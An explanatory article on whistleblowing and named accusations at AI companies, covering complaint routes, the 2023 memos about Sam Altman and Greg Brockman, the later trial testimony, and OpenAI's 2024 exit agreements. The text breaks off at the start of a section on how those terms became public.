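# Whistleblowing and Dissent About Named Staff at AI Developers

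## What it means to accuse a colleague by name, and where the accusation can go

Whistleblowing is the disclosure, usually by an employee, of wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation. At companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, most of the public argument about it concerns products and company decisions, including whether a model is safe to release or whether a firm keeps its safety promises. A named complaint goes further and attributes specific conduct to an identified person, such as a teammate, a manager or the chief executive. The employee may make it in a private meeting or on social media.

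Employees' reports matter because outsiders see little of what these companies do. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that broad confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the companies that might be at fault, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

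### Three kinds of complaint

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI developer sees a new model fail a test of whether it helps users carry out cyberattacks. A week later, the company releases the model.

The engineer might complain that the system is unsafe, because the model writes working attack code and the filters miss it. That is a safety concern, and it can be true even if everyone followed the rules.

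The engineer might instead accept that the launch committee knew about the failure, but complain about its decision not to wait. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, made a similar complaint about the company's whole direction when he left in 2024, criticising it for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety.

The engineer might instead allege that the head of evaluations knew about the failed test and told the committee that the model had passed. That complaint is about a person, and if misleading the committee broke a company rule, it is also a misconduct report, which normally leads to an investigation of the person accused. Allegations that a manager hid a result or punished a critic belong in the same category. So do the disputed memos about Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote for directors in 2023.

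Whether a report concerns safety or misconduct often depends on what somebody knew. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities, as an example of a safety concern, but treats an intentional violation of a safety policy as misconduct. A misconduct report can end in discipline. For a safety concern, OpenAI's Compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with sufficient information, and the company states that this is not a formal investigation. OpenAI asks staff who merely disagree with a decision to consider whether the people who made it had good intentions, reasoned soundly and debated it meaningfully. The invented case fits this scheme badly, since the committee may have reasoned well from a false report.

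Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that many whistleblower protections focus on violations of law, and that releasing a model in breach of a company's safety policy may be plainly risky yet legal.

### What changes when a complaint names someone

European law calls the person accused in a report the "person concerned." That person often has power over the accuser and may set the accuser's pay, write their performance review, or supervise the office that would investigate.

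The worry is retaliation, which means adverse treatment of someone because they raised a concern or helped another person raise one. OpenAI's definition covers dismissal and demotion as well as subtler treatment, such as a pattern of isolating someone. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Any employer needs an exception like that, but it is also where disputes start, because a manager who wants a critic gone can usually find some other fault to cite. A stated reason that conceals the real one is a pretext. In October 2026, for example, Mikita Balesni, one of three safety staff whom OpenAI had just dismissed, called the firings "pretextual"; OpenAI denied this and said that the three had broken rules on sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Timing alone rarely settles whether a reason is a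 pretext. It helps more to know how the company treated people who did the same thing but had not criticised anyone.

A claim that someone lied about a safety test can damage their career even if investigators later reject it, so the accused needs to hear the allegation and answer it before anyone decides. OpenAI promises a process that is fair to "complainants and subjects". These aims conflict because giving the accused more detail to respond to also makes it easier to guess who complained.

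Companies sometimes dispute whether a source is a whistleblower or merely a disgruntled employee, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* observes. The usual protection against this is a good-faith standard, which covers anyone who reasonably believes that their report is true or needs attention, even if it proves mistaken. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) promised to protect good-faith reports "no matter who is involved", including reports that turn out to be unsubstantiated. Disliking the accused doesn't rule out good faith, so an engineer who can't stand the head of evaluations can still report a failed test and meet the standard.

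Factional misuse, which means using a complaint mainly to weaken a rival or win a dispute, is harder to deal with, whether the complaint is true or false. OpenAI withdraws protection from people who raise concerns they know to be false or misleading. That rule doesn't apply to someone who saves a true complaint until the week of a rival's promotion, and it probably shouldn't, because a falsified safety test matters regardless of who reports it or why. A factional motive is a reason to examine the evidence more closely, especially anything the complainant heard from someone else and did not observe or check.

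### Whether to name anyone

The argument for naming starts from the fact that safety procedures depend on information that people pass upward, such as test results, incident logs and assurances that a review took place. If the person who supplies the information is dishonest, a better procedure may only change how the false information is presented. OpenAI's question about a safety concern is whether the decision-makers had sufficient information, and the head of evaluations could lie again when answering it.

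Directors can also dismiss a chief executive or strip a manager of a role, but they cannot tell from a complaint about "communication problems" whom to question or which records to request. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) draws a related lesson from November 2023, when OpenAI's directors removed Altman and he returned within days. It suggests that gaps in information between a board and senior managers can be extremely consequential. The paper is cautious about the press reports it relies on here, and about whether an internal auditor would have changed anything.

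One argument against naming a colleague comes from a tradition in accident research that goes back to the psychologist James Reason. He contrasted a person approach, which blames the individual closest to an error, with a system approach, which looks at all the conditions that contributed to it. His "Swiss cheese" model, summarised in *It is time to talk about people*, pictures an organisation's safeguards as slices with holes in them; harm gets through when the holes line up. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*, which follows Reason, says that blaming an individual is emotionally more satisfying but separates the unsafe act from its context, making it very hard to find the conditions that repeatedly lead people into error. *Unreliable numbers*, which discusses errors induced by bad design, adds that inquiries typically stop when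 they reach a human operator, and that a badly designed system can log an action the operator never intended.

In the invented case, the test software may have displayed an older, successful run, and the head of evaluations may have honestly reported what was on the screen. Dismissing that person would not fix the display, and it would teach the successor to write less down and admit less.

Reason meant this as an argument about mistakes, and it is a good one, but it is much weaker when applied to deliberate deception. When complaining, the accuser often cannot tell which of the two has happened. A careful named complaint can leave that question open. For example, the accuser might write that the head of evaluations told the committee on Tuesday that the model had passed, and that Monday's log records a failure. This identifies a person, an act and a piece of evidence without making a claim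 about intent.

### The routes, from nearest the accused to furthest

Nobody has to try the routes in order, and people often skip several.

The most direct option is to speak to the accused. Only two people learn of the complaint, and an innocent explanation can end the matter in minutes. But a guilty person gets a warning and time to hide evidence, and the accuser may have no proof that the conversation took place. The conversation may also change nothing. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the 2024 letter, said he had urged Altman the year before to "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but very little changed. This is only Kokotajlo's account, and it concerns a disagreement about the company's direction, not an accusation of misconduct.

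A manager who hears a complaint usually cannot keep it private. OpenAI expects its managers to escalate concerns promptly, so more people soon learn of the complaint. The risk to the accuser depends on the manager's position, since the manager may report to the accused or be the accused.

Human resources and compliance departments can open an investigation. At OpenAI, an investigator gathers documents, interviews those involved and shares names only with people who need to know them. The accused normally learns of the allegation by the time of the interview. The investigator then takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on an outcome, which is presumably more awkward when the accused is more senior. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI insiders, found no separate path in OpenAI's written policy for accusations against senior leaders, though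 it says one may exist in practice. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI also warns accusers that a policy's promises may not be enforceable in court and that company lawyers who handle a complaint must serve the company.

The same assessment cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This does not show that complaining internally is more dangerous than complaining externally, because most people probably complain internally first, and internal whistleblowers would then make up most of the cases even if the risks were equal.

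An anonymous line keeps the accuser's name from the investigators too. OpenAI's Integrity Line lets staff answer follow-up questions without identifying themselves, and the company says it has no access to metadata that would reveal them. Microsoft also offers anonymity to employees with concerns about its AI safety framework, according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). But the details in a report can identify its author. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to pursue a report that is too vague, yet if only three people saw a failed test, a precise report about it narrows the author down to those three. Colleagues may also resent the accuser. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says that staff have a reason to censor themselves when a product launch or a rise in the company's value rewards everybody at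 once, and recommends anonymous reports and credibly anonymous private interviews as remedies.

The board of directors is the first recipient with authority over a chief executive. The directors learn of the complaint, and their lawyers probably do too. The chief executive may sit on the board, and may also be the directors' main source of information about the company. At OpenAI, the Compliance team can pass a safety concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and the company may notify the Audit Committee of serious misconduct allegations. However, AIWI found no way for a dissatisfied employee to escalate directly. The signatories of the 2024 letter wanted a verifiably anonymous process that reached both boards and regulators. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* suggests that internal auditors could act as a trusted contact and take the case to the directors,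 but acknowledges that this is not a typical role for them.

Once a complaint goes to a regulator or legislature, the company no longer controls how it is handled. The company learns of the complaint when officials start asking questions, and managers may then work out who talked. OpenAI states that staff may go to outside authorities without telling the company, including the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Congress and the California attorney general's hotline. According to AIWI, OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC in July 2024. Insiders had objected that the company's agreements appeared to require permission before staff approached regulators, but OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar such disclosures. Besides exposure, the accuser's main risk is that the agency has no power over the conduct, since a manager can mislead a launch committee without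 breaking any law the agency enforces.

In court, the accusation usually becomes public on the day of filing. The accused gets a formal right to reply, and each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other, so the accuser may have to hand over their own messages too. Lawsuits are expensive and can provoke a countersuit. A courtroom is much further from the accused than the human resources office but gives them a fuller hearing, so taking an accusation further away doesn't necessarily make the process less fair to them.

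An accusation made through a journalist or on social media can reach the general public. A reporter will normally ask the accused for comment before publication, while someone posting on social media need not. The accuser risks being sued for defamation or breach of confidentiality and losing future job opportunities. Executives fear that staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing, as Transformer notes. Legal protection is weakest for public disclosure. In its terms for the European Union, OpenAI tells staff that the law may protect public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as an earlier report that produced no appropriate action, an imminent danger to the public, or a reasonable fear that someone would destroy the evidence. The 2024 letter's signatories similarly asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public after the official channels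 have failed them.

### Leaving

An employee can also resign. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or complain in order to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty discourages people from leaving, which gives their complaints time to work. The threat of leaving can also make complaints more effective, since managers listen to people they need to keep.

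Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, applies much the same reasoning to AI developers. He wants staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak in public, and he thinks this works partly because companies fear they will struggle to hire and keep talent. Quitting is less attractive when the complaint is about a named colleague. It ends the accused's control over the accuser's job, but it also ends the accuser's access to the evidence and leaves the accused in place. A company can also try to stop people who leave from speaking out, using a non-disparagement agreement in which they promise not to criticise the company or its people. OpenAI and Anthropic have both removed such terms from their standard agreements, according to AIWI.

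## OpenAI, 2023: the memos about Sam Altman and Greg Brockman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. Five days later, Altman was returning as chief executive and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Before the dismissal, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had secretly written two memos. One accused Altman of lying to his executives, and the other criticised Brockman.

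Most of what is public about the memos comes from a lawsuit Elon Musk filed in 2024. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, alleged that the company and its leaders had abandoned the nonprofit purpose he had paid for. Lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, the following spring. Everyone involved had a stake in the case. Musk's lawyers wanted Altman to look dishonest, and OpenAI's lawyers wanted the memo on him to look like hearsay. Sutskever still owned shares in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

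### How the memos came about

OpenAI's board had six members in the autumn of 2023. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company. The other three, known as the independent directors, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The board governed a nonprofit that controlled the business, so it could dismiss the chief executive without investors' approval.

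Sutskever talked to the independent directors before he wrote anything for them. Toner testified that the decision to remove Altman started partly with Sutskever reaching out to confide his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). After some of these conversations, one director, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. Sutskever could not remember the exact words, or whether all three directors had made the request together.

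Sutskever responded with a 52-page document. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". He then described episodes under headings such as "Pitting People Against Each Other" and "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". He testified that most of the screenshots, perhaps all of them, came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. When Musk's lawyer asked what he had hoped for, Sutskever said he wanted the directors to be aware of the problem, but that he considered "Termination" the appropriate action.

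He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he worried that it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he felt that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". Keeping a complaint from a powerful person while others investigate it is a common precaution, and many reporting rules require it. It becomes hard to defend when the decision is made before the accused has had any chance to answer, as happened here.

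Much less is known about the second memo. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a similar document critical of Brockman and sent it to the board, and that his lawyers had a copy. Musk's side complained that they had never received it. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reported that Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson declined to begin contempt proceedings but ordered Sutskever to produce the memo and complete his deposition by 5 November 2025, unless he obtained a stay. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* also reports an order to hand it over. The deposition revealed almost nothing about what Sutskever had accused Brockman of.

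Reports of the memos' length differ, probably because there were two memos. Lawyers showed Sutskever a 52-page exhibit about Altman, whereas the *New Yorker* later described roughly 70 pages of material. A memo about Brockman of fewer than 20 pages would account for the difference. This is an inference, because the lawyers argued about the second memo without saying how long it was, and the magazine may also have counted supporting documents.

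### What Sutskever had checked

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, spent much of her time asking where the claims came from. Sutskever had written, for instance, that Altman was "pushed out from YC for similar behaviors", referring to Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman ran before he worked full-time at OpenAI. Sutskever said that Murati had told him this, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. He had not asked Lightcap about it. Altman maintains that Y Combinator never fired him, and Paul Graham, who co-founded the firm, said publicly in 2024 that it had asked Altman to choose between it and OpenAI.

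Sutskever had also written that, as he understood it, the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. Murati was again his only source, and he did not check with Brockman, who had written in a 2015 blog post that he decided to leave. Asked why he hadn't checked, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him and that he "fully believed" what Murati told him.

Screenshots are better evidence than rumours of this kind. The memo included texts between Altman and Brockman, which Sutskever thought had also come to him through Murati. Directors could read what the two men had written without relying on her account, but they could not see any messages she had left out or hear the people in them explain themselves. The length of the file also did not show that many people supported the accusation, because most of the material had passed through one person.

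Sutskever suggested other people for the directors to talk to, including the senior staff members Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anybody had done so. He recalled no discussion with the other directors about approaching the people he had named. To his knowledge, nobody on the board spoke to Peter Welinder, whom he had listed as a witness. He also had not spoken to Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Altman and Murati that he described in the section on retaliation.

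Part of the memo did rest on Sutskever's own experience. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, a leading OpenAI researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run, and he regarded this as lying. He had directly witnessed his half of this, but he was also an aggrieved party who, in the same passage, had accused Altman of undermining him and pitting Pachocki against him. An honest misunderstanding about who was in charge of what could have looked much like lying to him.

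Sutskever has not withdrawn his accusations. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of one disputed episode, he said no, but added that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He now described secondhand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". By that standard, his memo was a good reason to hire an investigator but a poor basis for the immediate dismissal he had wanted.

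### Five days in November

The board announced on Friday 17 November that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. The directors had wanted to keep Brockman as an employee, but he resigned the same day.

Staff reacted far more strongly to Altman's removal than Sutskever had expected. He testified that he had thought they would not "feel strongly either way". In a meeting with the directors, executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that this outcome could be consistent with the mission, and said she put it more directly than that. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but his answer at the time was "definitely" no. Toner told the *Wall Street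 Journal* the month after the meeting that the directors had meant to strengthen OpenAI by removing Altman.

The most awkward fact for the directors was that Murati, who had supplied most of the evidence, said she had wanted Altman to stay. In recorded testimony played to the jury in 2026, she said that he had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her and others, but also that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She feared that the company was about to fall apart. Someone can think that a chief executive misleads colleagues and still judge a sudden dismissal to be worse. But the directors apparently either had not found out whether their main source wanted him dismissed or had gone ahead anyway. Sutskever thought it likely that he had shown her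 the final memo but had no definite memory of it.

Late on Sunday the board appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. By then Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was preparing to hire Altman, Brockman and other employees through a new subsidiary. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know about this at first.

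On Monday employees published a letter to the board, threatening to leave for the Microsoft subsidiary unless the directors brought back Altman and Brockman and all resigned. More than 700 of roughly 770 staff eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his "participation in the board's actions". He later testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

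The letter clearly showed that the directors had lost the staff's support, but it was poor evidence about whether Altman had lied. The signatories were reacting to an announcement that gave no details, and probably none of them except Sutskever and possibly Murati had read the memo. Many also had money at stake, since employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the directors had been able to publish even one well-documented episode, staff could have weighed it against their loyalty and financial interest.

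An agreement late on Tuesday ended the crisis. Altman and Brockman returned to the company but did not, at first, rejoin the board. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. The news site California Insider reports that Altman testified in 2026 that he had come back at the board's invitation because he "cared about the mission and the people". Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pressed him on the terms, which he said included getting rid of the old board and vetting a new one with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

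### The talks with Anthropic

During that weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival that Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees had founded. This episode is probably the strongest support for the suspicion that the dismissal was a takeover.

According to Sutskever, Toner told the directors on a board call, on Saturday or possibly Sunday, about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. On a second call, Anthropic's leaders, including both Amodeis, sounded excited but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever was "very unhappy", but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. The obstacles then ended the talks, which he described as extremely brief. At the trial he again confirmed that the meeting had taken place.

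Whether OpenAI's board or Anthropic made the first approach is still disputed. Press reports from November 2023, citing unnamed people, said the board approached Dario Amodei about a merger and about becoming chief executive, and that he declined both. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted Toner, but said in his next sentence that "they reached out with a proposal", apparently meaning Anthropic. He had heard only speculation about any earlier approach from Anthropic to a director. His testimony cannot settle the matter because he was describing a call that took place after the first contact.

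Eddy tried to connect the talks to older relationships. She had Sutskever confirm that Toner and Holden Karnofsky had both been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and that Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. These connections are real, and the directors should have thought about how they would look. But they do not show that anyone planned the merger before the dismissal. A board that had just lost its chief executive and might soon lose its staff had an obvious reason to call another AI developer that weekend, regardless of these connections.

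### Warning or power struggle

The testimony can be read as showing either that Sutskever gave a justified warning, which he and the other directors handled badly, or that he used the complaint as a weapon in a struggle for control of OpenAI.

The strongest evidence for a struggle is Sutskever's answer about timing. He said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and that he had been waiting for a moment when "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". That moment came after several directors left during 2023. He objected to the word "planning" because, he said, removal had not previously been feasible. But he was counting votes, and his own was decisive. With Altman and Brockman opposed, the three independent directors had half of a six-person board and needed him for a majority. Sutskever had made the complaint and compiled the evidence, and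 he also voted on the outcome.

A sincere whistleblower might also have waited. If Sutskever believed that Altman could suppress a complaint, taking it to a board full of Altman's friends would have exposed Sutskever and Murati and achieved nothing. But the delay undermines any claim of urgency, because someone who thinks the head of an AI company is dangerous and tells nobody in authority for a year is accepting that danger in the meantime.

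Reports of Sutskever's trial testimony make the delay sound more deliberate. According to Reuters, he spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. In his deposition, which preserves his answers in full, he had said that he considered removal for a year and collected the supporting screenshots after the directors asked for them. The deposition therefore doesn't support the idea that he spent the year secretly building a file.

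Other facts fit poorly with a bid for power. Sutskever does not seem to have lined up a successor, and he did not try to win over the staff. He opposed the merger that would have handed the company to new leaders. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reports that he owned $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when the board dismissed Altman. The removal put that fortune at risk, although Sutskever denied that he had been worried about his shares that weekend.

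His treatment of Toner is also hard to reconcile with a careful plot. In October 2023 she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as he recalled, praised Anthropic. He thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He and Altman discussed asking her to leave the board, and at least once he expressed support for the idea. Without her, the majority against Altman and Brockman would have been three to two instead of four to two, and a replacement friendly to Altman could have tied the board. The simpler explanation is that he had opinions about several colleagues and did not belong to a settled faction, though he may have been telling Altman what Altman wanted to hear.

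This evidence suggests that Sutskever was motivated more by a wish to warn the board than by a struggle for power, though his method can fairly be described as a power struggle. He and the independent directors relied on secrecy and a narrow majority to remove Altman, but the decision could only have lasted if other people had accepted their evidence. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

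### The WilmerHale review

The investigation came after the directors had dismissed Altman. As part of the settlement, OpenAI's new board set up a special committee of Taylor and Summers, which hired the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI announced the result in March 2024 and said the lawyers had interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that the investigators had interviewed him. He said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but had been too far removed from the inquiry to vouch for it.

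According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the former board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticised them for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or an opportunity for Altman to respond. Taylor said the board had full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined it.

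OpenAI and its defenders have relied heavily on this review, and its finding about process matches Sutskever's later criticism. WilmerHale's finding about safety explains why the directors acted. It does not establish that Altman had told the truth about safety procedures, since a board can dismiss someone for dishonesty without objecting to any particular product. More than a year later, Fortune (2025) still described the dismissal as a matter of leadership and communication with the board, "particularly regarding AI safety".

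OpenAI published only a summary of the inquiry's findings. According to Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, the *New Yorker* found that the inquiry had never produced a written report. A full report might have shown which of Sutskever's claims the lawyers had examined and what each witness had said. There can be decent reasons for not writing one, such as protecting witnesses or avoiding new lawsuits, but without it Altman has no detailed finding that clears him of any specific accusation, and his accusers cannot find out whether the investigators believed them.

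### The *New Yorker* investigation and Amodei's notes

The memos returned to public attention on 6 April 2026, when the *New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They had obtained Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei made while working on safety at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The reporters wrote that some directors had concluded from the memos that Altman could not be trusted with a role on which humanity's future might depend.

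Amodei had reached a similar view well before Sutskever wrote to the board. "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," he wrote in his notes. The most specific complaint that Tech Brew describes concerns the "merge and assist" promise in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with another developer that came closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely, and to let that developer use its resources. Amodei made this his main safety demand during the negotiations over Microsoft's 2019 investment. As the deal closed, he found out that Microsoft could veto any such merger.

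Amodei's notes are valuable because they do not depend on the screenshots that Murati passed to Sutskever in 2023. He wrote them when he was an employee, and his complaint about the veto concerns contract terms, which anyone with the contract could check. But he now runs OpenAI's main competitor, and he and Altman had been at odds before he left. Amodei and Sutskever, two of Altman's best-known accusers, had also been in conflict with each other. In a memo passage headed "Dario versus Greg, Ilya", Sutskever complained that Altman had failed to take a firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought Altman should have refused outright.

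In mid-2023 OpenAI publicly pledged a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team, co-led by Sutskever, whose task was to prevent advanced AI from disempowering or destroying humanity. The *New Yorker* reported that the team received only about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware, before OpenAI dissolved it.

Altman told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff" and that OpenAI would continue to run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". These remarks describe his priorities but do not address whether he misled particular people.

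### The trial

In late April and May 2026, a jury heard testimony from several of the people involved. Some of it was already public, because the court had released parts of the 2025 depositions in January. Toner said on video that the directors had acted on a "pattern of behavior" by Altman, not on any one cause, and that the pattern "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Jurors also watched a former director who had voted for the dismissal describe a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*).

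Murati's testimony mattered more, because she could speak about conversations that Sutskever had only heard about. She said her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She also said that he had pitted executives against one another and undermined her as chief technology officer. Her testimony supports two of the three charges on the first page of Sutskever's memo and part of the third. It is not a second source for the episodes he had learned about from her, but at the trial she repeated the substance under oath and in her own name, where OpenAI's lawyers could challenge her.

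Sutskever testified on 11 May and stood by the memo. He said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. He also disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, which would have given him a reason to go easy on the company and Altman.

Altman replied the next day. He disagreed with the witnesses who had called him dishonest and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he was not aware of some of the specific accusations, and he criticised how the board had handled his removal. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, adding that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings". The German broadcaster DW reports that he also denied Musk's central accusation, that he and Brockman had tried to "steal a charity". OpenAI argued that Musk himself had wanted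 a for-profit company, had failed to gain control of it, and was now trying to damage a competitor.

The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict gives little support to either side of the 2023 dispute, because Musk's case was about OpenAI's nonprofit purpose and his donations. The jurors did not have to decide whether Altman had lied to Murati or whether the directors had been right to dismiss him.

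### What has happened to the safety claims

Most of the passages that lawyers read to Sutskever concerned how Altman managed people, and only one clearly involved a safety procedure. In that passage, under a heading that accused Altman of lying to Murati, Sutskever described a dispute about GPT-4 Turbo and the deployment safety board, a panel that reviewed new models before release.

Murati has since testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go before the panel. She then checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's senior lawyer, and found that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing". Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her and also reports that she said Altman's statement was false.

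Sworn testimony from a participant now supports the claim that Altman's account differed from Kwon's. Sutskever knew less in 2023. He had not spoken to Kwon, and he admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the panel or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. Altman's intent is still in dispute. He could have misheard or oversimplified a lawyer's advice, and he generally answers such accusations by saying there were misunderstandings. Any messages or notes recording Kwon's advice would be better evidence than another witness to Altman's character.

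The claim that Altman withheld information from the directors has also gained some support. Shivon Zilis, who sat on the board until 2023, testified that it had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT in 2022 "without any semblance of board communication". Her testimony is consistent with Toner's remark about resistance to oversight. But Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so her account needs confirmation from the board's own minutes. Her testimony, if accurate, shows a failure of governance, but it does not show that ChatGPT was unsafe.

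The accusation that Altman retaliated against Murati for her feedback has weaker support. Murati said that he undermined her in her role, and the memo included a screenshot of her written review of him. But this was retaliation only if he undermined her because of the feedback, and Yoon, who had been in the room, was best placed to confirm or deny that.

The two broken promises in the *New Yorker* investigation are more concrete, and documents could settle both. The Microsoft contract would show what the veto covered, and OpenAI's records would show how much computing power the superalignment team received. Neither promise came up in the parts of the memo that lawyers discussed with Sutskever, although he had helped lead that team and could have described its reported shortage of computing power without relying on anyone else's screenshots.

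## OpenAI, 2024: exit agreements and criticism in public

In the months after Altman's return, few former OpenAI employees would speak publicly about the company. One reason was a contract OpenAI gave people when they left, which combined a lifelong promise not to criticise the company with a threat to take away equity they had already earned.

### What a departing employee had to sign

OpenAI gave employees much of their pay as units that entitled them to a share of the company's future profits. A unit vests once the employee has worked long enough to earn it. Most companies treat vested equity as the employee's permanent property, like salary already paid.

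OpenAI's terms required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose even their vested units. The phrase usually means a waiver of the right to sue over past events, so a new recruit who read the condition carefully might not have found it odd. But the release that departing employees received also contained a promise never to criticise OpenAI and a confidentiality clause that covered the release itself. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who had seen the agreement, reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024) that a former employee would break it merely by acknowledging that it existed.

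Leaked documents show that OpenAI gave some departing employees seven days to sign their exit agreements and resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. When one man declined to sign and took legal advice, the company stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him he might be unable to sell them. OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange, so staff could normally sell units only in sales the company arranged. Someone excluded from those sales would still own the units but might never get any money for them. An OpenAI spokesperson said that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked.

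According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum analysis of the exit agreement's terms, people who signed became personally liable for life, with no upper limit, for financial or reputational harm they later caused the company. This is an interpretation of the contract, and OpenAI is not known to have sued anyone on that basis.

Because of the secrecy clause, when a researcher left and said nothing, colleagues could not tell whether the researcher had no complaint or had signed a promise not to voice one. People who had signed also could not warn current employees about the agreement they would be given when they left. On one forum, users asked a former employee directly, in a thread titled *Can you confirm or deny whether you signed any NDA*. Only people who were free of the agreement could safely answer, so a refusal to answer was slightly suspicious, though some people just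 don't want to discuss a former employer.

### How the terms became public

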